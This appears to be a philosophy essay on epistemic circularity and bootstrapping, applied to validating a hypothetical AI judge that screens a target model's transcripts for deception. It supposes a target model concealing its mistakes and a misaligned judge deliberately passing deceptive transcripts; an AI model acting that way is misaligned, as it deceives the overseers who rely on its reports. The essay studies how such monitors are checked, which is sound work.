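In *Epistemic Bootstrapping* (2008), Jonathan Vogel considers a stricter principle against rule circularity, on which nobody can become justified in believing that a rule is reliable by applying that rule. The principle would rule out the reasoning of the driver who certifies her fuel gauge by believing its readings, and that of the crystal gazer. Without exceptions, it would also rule out the inductive argument for induction and any check on human memory. Any exception for memory and induction would need a reason why fuel gauges don't qualify too.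 The most plausible reason is that drivers have other ways to check the fuel level.

### Attempts to avoid the circle, and one that accepts it

Gerhard Schurz agrees with Hume that nobody can prove induction reliable without circular reasoning. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he tries to prove the weaker claim that a certain strategy is optimal among the available methods. He calls the strategy meta-induction because it applies induction to methods of prediction.

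Imagine a game with many rounds. In each round, several methods predict a number between 0 and 1, and then everyone learns the true number. A method loses points according to how far its prediction was from the truth. The meta-inductivist sees the other predictions before making one, and predicts a weighted average of them, giving more weight to methods that have done better so far. With m methods and n rounds, one version of the strategy has an average score that falls short of the best method's by at most:

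√(m/n)

For five methods, this is about 0.07 after 1,000 rounds and 0.007 after 100,000. The mathematical proof does not assume that the future resembles the past. The strategy would come to favour crystal gazing if that had the best record, but it favours scientific induction because that has had a better record. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, likewise argues that people can justify induction deductively, without circularity, relative to a particular end.

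The guarantee is only as good as the best available method, which may still be bad. It also requires knowing the true result after each round. Suppose the five methods are AI judges, and a laboratory uses J's verdicts as the true results. J will then have a perfect record, and the strategy will give it more and more weight however often it is wrong. Schurz's proof avoids circularity in justifying induction, but it cannot remove circularity from the data.

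John Norton (2021), in a draft chapter also called *The Problem of Induction*, argues that there is no universal rule of induction to justify. On his view, particular facts license particular inferences. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all samples do, because samples of an element generally share a melting point. We can't make the same kind of inference about all wax from a few samples that melt at 91°C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

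These facts need evidence too, and tracing that evidence back eventually leads in circles. Norton replies that circles of support are common in science, and that a critic has to show that a given circle does harm, either because it produces a contradiction or because it leaves too many answers open. A universal rule that supports itself does the second kind of harm, since incompatible rules could also support themselves. For J, Norton's view means looking at particular facts, such as whether transcript 1,001 is the same kind as the 1,000 that people checked.

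Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts a kind of circularity in his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Nobody can examine their own reasoning from outside it, so he recommends using all of our current methods to examine those same methods, and changing whatever looks wrong. He doesn't expect this to persuade someone who reasons counter-inductively. He also denies that a rule is beyond criticism just because its justification is unavoidably circular. In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton makes the related argument that we can use induction to assess methods because we already use it to assess claims about the world, and methods don't seem to have a fundamentally different status.

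Yudkowsky's advice is much more demanding than using a rule to justify itself. Unlike the crystal gazer, who consults only the crystal, a person who follows his advice can reflect on induction using arithmetic, memories of past mistakes and anything else they know, and these may count against the rule.

### A rubric that approves itself

An AI judge often works from a rubric or a set of written principles. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether J's rubric is any good, and asks J to assess the rubric by its own criteria. The rubric reads:

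> This rubric identifies trustworthy documents. A trustworthy document states its purpose at the start because its author has nothing to hide, gives reasons because its author has thought the matter through, and admits no mistakes because its author has made none.

J applies the criteria correctly. The rubric states its purpose at the start, gives a reason for each criterion and acknowledges no mistakes, so J classifies it as trustworthy. If the rubric is trustworthy, its claims are true, including the claim that these criteria identify trustworthy documents. The laboratory has used the rubric to conclude that the rubric is reliable, which is rule-circular.

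The rubric is terrible at detecting deception. Suppose all 1,000 transcripts state a purpose and give reasons, so that only the last criterion makes a difference. In 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, the target model conceals a mistake and admits nothing. In 300 of the 900 honest ones, it openly reports a mistake. J now gives these verdicts:

| | J flags | J passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 10 | 90 | 100 |
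| Honest | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 310 flags (about 3%) are correct. Flagging transcripts at random would do better, since 10% of them are deceptive. A flag from this rubric is therefore evidence of honesty, and a developer who used the verdicts as rewards would train the target model to hide its mistakes. J would still assess the rubric the same way, whatever the transcripts contained.

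In this respect the self-approving rubric is worse than Black's argument, which uses past successes that people had to observe as its premise. J's assessment of the rubric depends only on the rubric's wording, so it is more like the crystal gazer's announcement than a track record.

A fifty-word rubric that rewards answers of fewer than twenty words fails its own test, but it may still be good at grading short answers. Papineau makes a similar point about science. Researchers can identify the virus that causes chickenpox by ruling out other viruses. This procedure may be reliable even though it can't show that the cause had to be a virus, and so can't establish its own reliability.

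It also doesn't help much that some methods would usually fail their own test. Cíntora Gómez discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's remark that diviners who use dreams to predict the future don't normally dream that dreaming is a reliable method, and answers that one such dream might be enough. Passing is even easier to arrange for a developer, who can reword a rubric until J passes it without changing which transcripts J gets wrong.

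J's comments on a rubric can still be useful. If J points out that two criteria conflict, people can confirm this by reading the criteria, so the evidence for the conflict doesn't depend on J's judgment.

### Whether the defence reaches AI judges

The best argument for tolerating rule circularity is that people have no alternative to induction. They can't plan a meal or test a theory without expecting some things to continue as before. This argument doesn't apply to J, which is more like the fuel gauge, because people can check J's verdicts against the logs or stop using it.

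The presumption of innocence therefore gives little reason to trust J. It applies to methods that people have to start from, and J is not one of them. It also stops applying when there are specific reasons for doubt, such as the differences in leniency that Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured between judges.

A laboratory could try to rely on Papineau instead, because he extends his defence to methods that people can do without. He thinks the methods of modern physics are not natural to human beings, and that many societies managed without them. This raises the worry that our method is probably unreliable, because people have used many incompatible methods and most of them must have been unreliable. Papineau replies that the methods differ in relevant ways, since one may use controlled experiments and mathematical precision where others relied on hearsay and guesswork.

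The same worry arises if five rubrics lead to conflicting verdicts on the same transcripts. Where all five differ, at most one can be right, so the laboratory needs a reason to prefer its own. The fact that its rubric passes its own test isn't a reason if the other four also pass theirs. A better match with the logs would be one, but the logs are outside evidence. So even Papineau's generous version of the defence leads the laboratory back to checking J against something else.

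Such a check still relies on induction, because it uses J's record on some transcripts to predict its performance on others. A sceptic about induction can object to it, as they can to every other empirical claim. But the check doesn't assume that J is reliable, so it isn't circular as an argument about J.

The case is harder when no other assessor is available for a task, for example when transcripts are too long and technical for any person to follow and there are no logs to compare them with. J is then more like a basic source such as memory or perception. If rule circularity is acceptable for methods that people can't replace, it might seem acceptable here.

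A laboratory can do without J more easily than anyone can do without induction. If it gives up J, it loses the answer to one question and may have to delay a product or keep the target model away from important work, but its staff can still reason about everything else, including the risk of using J. Someone who gave up induction couldn't even assess that risk. Being the only assessor is a practical reason to consult J, but it doesn't show that J is reliable, because an unreliable judge could be the only assessor too. Some philosophers, such as Crispin Wright, hold that people are entitled to trust certain assumptions without evidence, but such an entitlement would not be evidence that J is accurate.

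People may also be able to check J on shorter transcripts that they can follow. On Norton's view, they then need a fact that justifies extending the results to long transcripts, such as that J's error rate stays steady as length increases. Evidence for such a fact may be limited, especially if deception takes different forms in long tasks. If there isn't enough, the laboratory has to decide whether to use J even though nobody knows how accurate it is on long transcripts.

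## The reliabilist defence of circular track records

Van Cleve's defence of induction works only if induction is in fact reliable, and Alston defends circular track records in much the same way. He thinks a track record that uses perception to check perception can still justify trust in perception, as long as perception is reliable.

Reliabilism is the simplest theory on which a circular track record can justify a belief, and it doesn't require the believer to know that the process behind the belief is reliable. A reliable process mostly produces true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it, so for Alston, eyesight can be reliable even if it would fail in a world run by a deceiving demon. Reliabilism is a form of externalism, which says that facts outside a person's awareness can help to justify what they believe. Internalists reply that whatever justifies a belief must be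 something the believer can become aware of, for instance by reflecting.

### How a circular argument could justify its conclusion

Suppose Maria draws up Alston's track record for perception herself. Its first line is that she formed the perceptual belief that there is a tree outside, and there is a tree outside. If reliabilism is true and perception is reliable, the argument can justify its conclusion in these steps:

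1. Maria looks out of the window and comes to believe that there is a tree outside. A reliable process produced this belief, so it is justified. She has never asked whether perception is reliable, and reliabilism doesn't require her to.
2. By introspection, she believes that she formed the belief about the tree by looking. Introspection is also reliable, so this belief is justified.
3. She joins the two beliefs into the first line of the argument, and then does the same for a large and varied sample.
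4. She infers that perception is reliable. This is a good inductive inference from justified premises, so the conclusion is justified too.

The argument would fail if Maria had to be justified in believing the conclusion before she could be justified in believing the premises. Alston denies this, because although she relies on perception in practice when she looks at the tree, she can do so without a justified belief that perception is reliable. She can then acquire that justified belief from the argument. The same holds on any theory that lets perception justify beliefs without a prior justified belief in its reliability, so the defence doesn't depend on reliabilism.

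Alston also argues against requiring the prior belief. Suppose that a certain kind of experience justifies a belief only when the person is also justified in thinking such experiences reliable. The experience and that extra justification together form a new condition, and we can ask whether the person must be justified in thinking this condition reliable too. The demands never end unless some condition is sufficient by itself. Alston asks, "But if at some point, why not at the outset?", where the condition is the experience alone.

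Maria may feel cheated when she notices that she relied on perception all along. Alston thinks this could stop her from drawing the conclusion but wouldn't change how well her premises support it.

### The crystal gazer's track record

A crystal gazer can give the same argument, checking each vision by looking into the crystal again. The reliabilist can answer, as Van Cleve did about counter-induction, that the source is unreliable and so justifies nothing. But Alston himself points out that people ask whether a source is reliable to separate sources they can trust from those they can't. It doesn't help them to hear that a source's record can establish its reliability if the source is reliable, which he compares to offering "a stone instead of bread".

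A laboratory choosing between J and a judge that flags transcripts at random would have the same trouble, because each judge would score 100% against its own labels.

The meaning of "reliable" also matters. If a process counts as reliable when at least 90% of the beliefs it produces are true, then even believing the judge that always answers "honest" is a reliable process. The judge's circular track record could then justify the belief that the judge is reliable, and that belief would be true.

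Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, concludes that circular track records never justify their conclusions. He compares using one to smelling milk with a heavy cold. The milk would smell the same whether it was fresh or sour, so the lack of a sour smell is no reason to drink it. A circular record also looks the same whether or not the source is reliable. Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander, in their commentary on Bondy, object that he assumes internalism by requiring people to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. They add that his principle would lead to scepticism, because a deceiving demon could give us the same experiences we have now.

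Bondy's *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* therefore makes the case in terms a reliabilist can accept. Inferring that a source is reliable from its own circular record is itself a process of forming beliefs, so we can ask how often it leads to the truth. Many unreliable sources can produce such records, so the process is probably unreliable. If so, the inference would not pass justification from Maria's premises to her conclusion, even if those premises are justified. Bondy thinks perception escapes the objection because accurate perceptions vastly outnumber hallucinations, whereas reliable sources don't outnumber unreliable ones to anything like that degree.

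Suppose a laboratory has ten judges, four of which are reliable. It tests each judge against that judge's own verdicts, and all ten pass. The laboratory concludes that all ten are reliable and is right about four. If nine had been reliable, it would have been right about nine. A reliabilist might call the inference reliable in the second case, but the laboratory would have done just as well by declaring all ten judges reliable without testing them, so its success would come from having good judges and not from the test. Bondy's objection seems right for AI judges, even if it leaves open whether perception is a special case.

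### Having justification and convincing someone else

Alston could still be right that Maria is justified, even if she can't convince a doubter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of showing that something is true. In the first, Maria shows that perception is reliable if she has a good argument with justified premises. In the second, she must give an argument that her audience will accept. Someone who distrusts perception will also reject her premises, so her track record can't show them that perception is reliable in this second sense.

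Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, think this is a more serious loss than Alston allowed. On their account, persuading someone rationally means giving them a reason they would recognise as one, by their own principles, if they reasoned consistently. A circular argument for a source's reliability can't give such a reason to someone who is challenging that reliability. They compare this to being unable to defend one's basic moral principles. A person needn't answer every challenge, but people who have to make decisions together need to be able to answer some of them. Goldman, in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, makes the related point that a speaker may be justified in believing an argument's premises and conclusion without being able to pass that justification on to every hearer.

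People often validate a judge for someone else, such as a customer, a regulator or a colleague who has to decide whether to release the target model. A developer who says "J's verdicts justify my trust in J, provided J is reliable" might be right, but hasn't given that colleague any reason to believe J is reliable.

A developer might answer that nobody can give a complete justification, and Alston agrees. Suppose Maria tries to show that every belief she uses is justified. She defends her belief about the tree by citing the principle that perceptual beliefs are normally justified. Alston holds that this principle is true only if perception is reliable, so she must now defend perception's reliability, which is where she started. This is premise circularity, and he concludes that no belief can have what he calls "full reflective justification". But the colleague is asking for much less. Comparing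 J with logs doesn't prove that eyesight and memory are reliable, but the colleague already trusts both.

### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge, and the threat of scepticism

Ernest Sosa tries to explain both what Maria has at the start and what reflection adds. She has animal knowledge of the tree if her belief is true and she formed it reliably or, as he often puts it, through a competence. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of her own sources, including knowledge that they are reliable. According to a review of *Reflective Knowledge* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Sosa thinks a person with animal knowledge is missing something if they can answer only "Maybe I do and maybe I don't" when asked whether they know.

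On this view, circularity can be virtuous. Maria uses perception to learn that perception is reliable. Her beliefs then fit together better, and her animal knowledge becomes reflective knowledge. Stewart Cohen and James Van Cleve object that she has repeated exactly the same steps and only given the result a better name. Battaly (2012), in *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, also argues that circularity is damaging, although it doesn't stop people from being justified in their perceptual beliefs.

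A developer can easily get coherence from J. J could produce verdicts, explanations of those verdicts and an account of why the explanations are trustworthy that all agree with one another. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if it included something J did not produce.

The main reason for tolerating some circularity is that the alternative looks like scepticism. Suppose we forbid it by accepting two principles:

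1. We can know something from a source only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of its reports are true.

If we have only one source, we can't gain knowledge from it before knowing that it is reliable, or know that it is reliable before gaining knowledge from it. A second source helps only if we already know that it is reliable, and since our sources are limited, we eventually return to one we have already used. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Van Cleve and others have argued that only externalism avoids scepticism.

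Bergmann, in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, thinks this goes too far, although he is an externalist himself. The strictest internalism does lead to scepticism, because it requires a person to be able to judge that something supports their belief, that something supports that judgment, and so on without end. Milder internalists can avoid this regress by allowing some beliefs to be justified without an argument, but then they too must let people use those beliefs in a circular track record. Bergmann concludes that any view with a chance of avoiding scepticism allows some circular justification.

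This is a good reason not to ban every circular argument, but it doesn't apply to J, which is not a basic source. We can accept the first principle for J and refuse to learn from its verdicts until we know it is reliable, without becoming sceptics about anything else.

### Malignant and benign circularity

If some circular arguments are acceptable, the externalist has to explain why others are plainly bad. Bergmann gives an example of a bad one, in which a juror doubts whether a witness named Hank is trustworthy. A second juror reports having heard Hank say that he is, and the first juror declares the matter settled.

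Bergmann distinguished malignant from benign circularity in a 2004 paper and again in a 2006 book. Circularity is malignant if, before forming the circular belief, the person seriously questions or doubts the source, or should. Otherwise it is benign. A person seriously doubts a source if they withhold judgment about whether it is trustworthy or believe that it isn't.

The explanation relies on defeaters, which are reasons that remove the justification a belief would otherwise have. If a wall looks red to someone, they are normally justified in believing that it is red. If a reliable friend tells them that it is white, they have a reason to think the belief is false. If they learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, they have an undercutting defeater, because the wall may still be red but its looking red is no longer a reason to believe so. Bergmann holds that serious doubt about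 a source undercuts every belief based on it. This includes the premises of any track record built from the source's reports, so the track record can't remove the doubt. Merely considering the possibility that the source is unreliable, as philosophers do when they imagine a deceiving demon, doesn't undercut those beliefs.

Alston seems more permissive. He thinks that someone who relies on perception, but has become puzzled about whether they have good reasons to, can use its track record to reassure themselves. On Bergmann's view, this works only if the person is puzzled but not yet withholding judgment. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about their own faculties, but thinks people rarely have such doubts. It is plausible that people rarely doubt their eyesight, but much less plausible that they rarely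 doubt AI judges.

Bondy tests the distinction by changing the example so that the juror has no doubts about Hank and no reason for any. While the juror is considering what grounds there are for thinking Hank reliable, someone mentions that Hank says he's reliable. By Bergmann's criterion this circularity is benign, but Bondy thinks the juror has obviously gained no reason to trust Hank. If so, doubt doesn't separate good circular arguments from bad ones.

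Delaplante and Alexander reply that if Hank had called himself unreliable, the juror should have trusted him less, so perhaps his claim to be reliable should count a little in his favour. They are right that it counts in his favour, but the effect may be tiny. Suppose half of all witnesses are reliable, and that 99% of the reliable ones and 90% of the unreliable ones would call themselves reliable. The claim then raises the probability that Hank is reliable from 50% to about 52%, whereas a denial would have lowered it to about 9%. The claim therefore gives the trusting juror very little evidence, and how much it gives depends on how often unreliable witnesses make the same claim, not on whether he had doubts.

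Bondy also finds it odd that a sceptic could gain justified beliefs by becoming less reflective. Bergmann has a partial answer, because a person who should be doubting gains no justification by ceasing to doubt. But if the sceptic's doubts were groundless, forgetting them would apparently allow the circular argument to justify its conclusion.

Lynch and Silva use a story about Susan and Sally to raise a different problem. Susan sees a lake and believes there is one. Sally has the same experience, but believes that she is in a computer simulation and that there is no lake. Each could use a circular track record to support her own way of forming beliefs. Susan realises this and suspends judgment about whether hers is reliable. Lynch and Silva think we can't blame her, yet on Alston's view she is still justified in trusting her method and may know that she is. It seems wrong to suspend judgment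 while believing that one has this justification. Bergmann could say that Susan's doubt defeats her argument, but Lynch and Silva can't see why meeting Sally should require her to doubt, since she could always have imagined someone like Sally.

A more radical view is that circularity never explains what is wrong with these arguments. On this view, people should weigh all their evidence together, including any reason for doubt, and draw the conclusion that fits it best. Suppose a woman learns that a drug she took damages memory in half of the people who take it, so she should now doubt her memory. Over the next month she remembers 30 appointments, and each time she arrives, someone is expecting her. It seems reasonable for her to conclude that her memory is fine, although she needs memory to know how the earlier appointments turned out. Bergmann could say that much of her evidence comes from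 her eyesight. But she is still relying on her memory, which she had good reason to doubt, and her reasoning looks sound.

If this is right, Bergmann's distinction misclassifies both cases. The trusting juror's argument is worthless even though the juror has no doubts. The woman has doubts, but her argument is good because she could have found nobody expecting her, which would have been evidence against her memory. A lack of doubt doesn't make a circular argument good, though serious doubt still matters because it prevents anyone from simply taking a source's word.

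### Three people and Judge J

Suppose three people see the same report, in which J supplied the labels for the 1,000 transcripts and scored 100%.

The first is a new developer who has never heard of an AI judge failing and has no reason to suspect J. Bergmann's criterion puts her in the benign category, so the remaining question is whether her premises are justified. Overall, 91.5% of J's verdicts are true, which may be enough for a reliabilist. But if we treat believing J's passes and believing J's flags as separate processes, the first produces true beliefs 95.5% of the time and the second only 57%, so her premises about the 105 flagged transcripts would be unjustified. Either way, 85 of her 1,000 premises are false, and even in this best case for the defence, the perfect score supports the false conclusion that J almost never makes a mistake.

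The second is an auditor who suspects that J is misaligned and deliberately passes deceptive transcripts. If he withholds judgment about J, his doubt undercuts every verdict in the report, and another 10,000 verdicts would not help. He can still use J's output when he can check it without trusting J. If J cites a step where the target model reported a successful test, and the log shows that the test failed, his evidence is the log. If he listed misalignment as a possibility only because his checklist requires it, he may be as confident in J as the developer is, although readers of his audit may not be.

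The third developer also has no doubts, but only because she never opened a colleague's report that J often misses deception by omission. By Bergmann's criterion, her circular argument is malignant, because she should doubt J. Philosophers call the unread report a normative defeater, meaning a reason that someone ought to have taken into account. They disagree about how widely such defeaters apply. Sanford Goldberg and Jonathan Matheson argue that people capable of reflection can't have merely animal knowledge, and Melis (2023) replies to them in *Normative Defeaters and the Alleged Impossibility of Mere Animal Knowledge*. The developer's case doesn't depend on that dispute, because reading reports about J is part of her job.

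### Whether known failures are a standing defeater

Anyone who works with AI judges can find evidence that these judges fail, such as the false alarms from the first MagicSchool monitor. If such results give everyone in the field a reason to doubt any untested judge, then few developers are like the first developer, who had no such reason, and almost every circular validation of a judge is malignant by Bergmann's criterion.

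A source's failures elsewhere don't automatically make it untrustworthy. People know that hallucinations happen and still reasonably believe their eyes, because hallucinations are a small share of experience. Whether trust is reasonable depends on how common failures are in similar cases. For a new judge detecting deception in long transcripts, nobody knows that failures are rare, and the best comparisons show large differences between designs. We should therefore withhold judgment about its reliability until someone has tested that model and prompt together on that task. There is less reason for doubt where judges have a good record against outside evidence, such as on a narrow task where people have already checked them many times.

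A good result on transcripts labelled from logs would also remove the doubt, because it would give the developer a reason to trust J that doesn't depend on J's own judgments. But her decision to validate J suggests that she hasn't yet settled whether it is reliable. Circular justification is supposed to be safe for sources that nobody has reason to question, and people seldom validate such sources.

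### Computational reliabilism

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended what they call computational reliabilism, mainly for scientific simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. They hold that people can be justified in trusting the results of such a simulation if it is a reliable process. Durán has since extended the approach to medical AI.

The approach suits AI judges in one respect, since nobody can trace each step by which J reaches a verdict. It also requires more than the simple reliabilism that Alston's crystal gazer can exploit. Durán and Formanek list grounds for attributing reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

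When the system is an AI judge, however, these grounds too can rest on AI-derived evidence. For example, if J or a related model recorded which uses succeeded, the history of successes is another bootstrapped track record. A laboratory can use computational reliabilism to decide what kinds of evidence to collect, but it still has to check where each piece came from.

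## The easy-knowledge objection

Reliabilists usually respond to the crystal gazer example by saying that crystal gazing isn't reliable. That response doesn't work for a case Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, because the source in it is reliable. His case is the full version of the fuel gauge example, with a driver named Roxanne.

### Roxanne and the evaluator

Roxanne's gauge works well, but she has no reason to think that it does or that it doesn't. In Barnett's telling, the gauge is also her only source of information about the fuel, since she can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it recently. On Day One the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she combines the two beliefs and concludes that the reading is correct. On Day Two the gauge reads "¼", and she concludes in the same way that it is correct again.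 By the end of Day Ten she believes the gauge has been right every time, and she infers that it is reliable.

Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, checks these steps against a basic form of reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the person has no defeaters. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". Believing the gauge is also a reliable process, because the gauge is reliable. She then deduces that the reading matches the tank, and generalising from a long record of matches is reliable too. So reliabilism seems to count her conclusion that the gauge is reliable as justified, even though she has only read the gauge repeatedly and never checked the tank any other way.

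An evaluator can do the same with Judge J. She has 500 transcripts and no opinion about whether J is reliable. J flags transcript 1, so she believes that the target model was deceptive and writes "deceptive" in a column headed "what happened". She then compares J's verdict with the column and notes that J was right. J passes transcript 2, so she writes "honest" and again marks J as right. By her record, J is right about all 500 transcripts, and she infers that it is reliable.

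To give her the same advantages as Roxanne, suppose this version of J is right 99.9% of the time. Her conclusion is then true, and so is almost everything in her column, but it still seems wrong to say she has found out that J is reliable. In a laboratory, one person might fill in the column and another might compute J's agreement with it months later, without knowing where the entries came from. Neither would feel that they were reasoning like Roxanne.

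### Cohen's principle

Stewart Cohen gave the problem its usual name, the problem of easy knowledge, in 2002. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride 2017) discusses the principle from Cohen's article that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. This principle would stop Roxanne on Day One. Barnett defends a version for justification, on which a person may believe something because a source reports it only if they have prior justification for thinking the source reliable.

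Justification for thinking a source reliable is "prior" here if it doesn't depend on trusting that source, regardless of when it was acquired. Jackson argues in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* that the whole issue depends on this kind of priority. The evaluator may have read a glowing report about J years ago, but if the report's labels came from J, it gives her no prior justification for thinking J reliable.

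Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, shows that replacing reliabilism with a theory that has stricter requirements for the believer isn't enough to solve the problem in Roxanne's case. Many internalists are evidentialists, who hold that a person's evidence is what justifies their beliefs. On one such view, which James Pryor calls dogmatism, a card's looking red justifies me in believing that it is red, unless I have a reason for doubt. I don't also need a reason to think that my colour vision is reliable.

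Cohen imagines testing his colour vision on this basis. Somebody holds up a series of coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he believes that it is red and concludes that his colour vision worked. The next looks green, and he reasons the same way. After more cards, he infers that his colour vision is reliable. He is fully aware of his evidence this time, but the test is no better than Roxanne's.

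Becoming an internalist doesn't let the evaluator avoid the objection either. She might say that she accepts J's verdicts because she finds J's explanations convincing, which she can tell by reflection. But if a convincing explanation is enough by itself to justify accepting a verdict, then 500 convincing explanations give her 500 "correct" verdicts, and she can infer that J is nearly always right when its explanations are convincing.

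### Barnett's argument in five steps

Barnett breaks Roxanne's reasoning into steps so that anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to say which step they reject:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full on Day One.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct on Day One.
3. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors on Days One to Ten.
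4. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.
5. Therefore, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

A few philosophers accept the conclusion. James Van Cleve accepts it because he thinks the alternative is scepticism, and Michael Bergmann accepts some cases of bootstrapping. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) shows the appeal of this position by asking why, if a method is legitimate, nobody should be able to use it to certify itself. But anyone who takes this position has to say that Roxanne has learned something about her gauge just by looking at it.

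Barnett rejects step 1, as anyone who accepts Cohen's principle must, and he thinks it is the natural step to reject. If Roxanne has no reason to think the gauge is reliable, she has no reason to rule out that it is unreliable and its reading wrong, so she shouldn't believe the reading. On this view, the evaluator would go wrong at transcript 1, before she had any record to generalise from.

This looks right for gauges, but it is hard to apply to everything. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, gives the example of a young child who sees a red cube and knows that it is there. The child may be too young even to think that her eyesight is reliable. If knowledge requires that thought, or reasons for it, children know very little. Altschul calls this over-intellectualising, and many philosophers would rather keep step 1 and reject a later step to avoid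 it.

### The red wall

Rejecting step 2 means saying that Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", but not that the gauge is correct. This sounds absurd, because the first two beliefs entail the third. Whether it is absurd depends on a distinction between two principles about deduction.

Under the transmission principle, someone who justifiably believes p and can tell that p entails q can become justified in believing q by inferring it from p. Under the weaker closure principle, that person has some justification for believing q, but it may come from something other than that inference.

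Closure can hold even when transmission fails. Suppose a wall looks red to Maria, and she justifiably believes that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white wall with red light shining on it. But she can't learn this by making the inference, because a white wall under red light would have looked the same to her, so transmission fails. Closure may still hold, because Maria may have other grounds for thinking that the wall isn't white under red light, perhaps that people rarely light walls that way. Barnett finds it plausible that she needs such grounds before the wall's appearance can justify her in believing that it is red.

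The same thing happens with J's verdicts. If transcript 7 is honest, it isn't a deceptive transcript that J has wrongly passed. But if the evaluator believes it is honest only because J passed it, she can't use that belief to rule out this mistake, since J would also have passed the transcript if it had made the mistake. The pass actually makes this mistake slightly more likely. Of the original 1,000 transcripts, 40 were deceptive and passed, so the chance that a transcript is one of these is 4% before J gives its verdict and about 4.5% (40 in 895) once J has passed it.

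Altschul uses this idea to stop the bootstrapping at the equivalent of step 2. He borrows the philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between entitlement, which a person can have without being able to give reasons, and justification, which involves reasons the person can reach by reflecting. A child, for example, is entitled to believe what she sees. Altschul holds that this entitlement doesn't pass from her belief that there is a red cube to the belief that her eyesight was accurate.

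But failure of transmission doesn't by itself get rid of step 2. Barnett's step requires only that Roxanne have some justification for believing that the gauge was correct, wherever it comes from. If closure is true, she has such justification. But she has no other information about the tank or the gauge, so it is hard to say what it could be.

Crispin Wright's theory of entitlement offers one answer. A person is entitled to an assumption without evidence only if they have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure. Someone looking at a wall might then be entitled to assume that the world isn't an elaborate illusion, and closure would survive because this entitlement doesn't come from looking at the wall. The evaluator can't claim the same entitlement to assume that J is accurate, because she could try to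 justify that assumption by comparing J's verdicts with logs, and the assumption that the logs are accurate is usually much more secure.

Other philosophers give up closure. Fred Dretske argued in 1970 that a zoo visitor may know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a cleverly disguised mule. Similarly, on relevant-alternatives theories of knowledge, a person has to rule out only the relevant alternatives to know something, and a disguised mule normally isn't one. Bradley (2014) argues in *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems* that such theories can also deal with bootstrapping.

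Barnett thinks giving up closure has a serious drawback. If Roxanne believes that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly be right to disbelieve that the gauge is correct, or to remain undecided about it. That leaves only belief, so anyone who denies that she is justified in believing it may have to say that no attitude she could take would be justified. Even if we accept this consequence in the case of disguised mules, giving up closure helps little with J, because a mistaken verdict is an ordinary possibility. An evaluator who doesn't know how often J is wrong has to treat that possibility as relevant.

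### From one reading to a record of no errors

Someone might accept that Roxanne is justified in believing each reading is correct but deny that she is justified in believing all ten are, because small risks of error add up. Similarly, an author may reasonably believe every sentence in a long book while believing that the book contains a mistake.

This is a fair objection to the evaluator's use of 500 transcripts. Even if J is right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in 500 verdicts is only 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. But she can avoid the objection by stopping at 50, where the chance of no errors is about 95%. A judge that is right 90% of the time would have only about a 0.5% chance of making no errors in 50 verdicts. So if her trust in each verdict is justified, she can reasonably believe that a record of 50 contains no errors, which would suggest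 that J is very accurate.

Barnett makes the same point about the gauge. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of ten correct readings is 99%. A gauge that picks at random among five readings would get ten in a row right about once in ten million attempts. Appealing to accumulated risk therefore doesn't let Roxanne avoid the conclusion.

The second calculation also makes step 4 hard to reject. Anyone who rejects it has to say that Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge has been right ten times in a row, but not in believing that it is reliable. She would then have to accept that ten correct readings might be a fluke.

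Several philosophers have nonetheless tried something like this. According to Barnett, Vogel accepts step 4 for fuel gauges but rejects the corresponding step for basic rules of inference, and Pryor rejects it for perception. Jesper Kallestrup and the reliabilist Hilary Kornblith reject a version about knowledge in typical cases of bootstrapping. Kallestrup's *Bootstrap and rollback* (2012) criticises attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge and argues that such arguments suffer from a new and more general kind of epistemic circularity.

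One way to defend the rejection is to understand reliability as more than past accuracy. As Altschul explains, Vogel treats a reliable process as one that would also produce mostly true beliefs in slightly different circumstances. A perfect record doesn't guarantee this. But people normally take a long run of success as good evidence of how a thing would perform, so there must be a special reason not to do so here. Vogel's reason is that he bans using a rule to establish its own reliability.

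Cohen responds to the ban by imagining an oracle who tells him that if his colour vision ever works a certain number of times in a row, it is reliable. He looks at that many cards, trusting his eyes each time, and can then deduce that his colour vision is reliable. If the ban covers this deduction, it violates closure, because he is justified in believing both premises of a simple deduction but not its conclusion. If the ban covers only inductive steps, it lets him accept the conclusion even though his test was no better than before. Either way, the last step doesn't seem to be the source of the problem.

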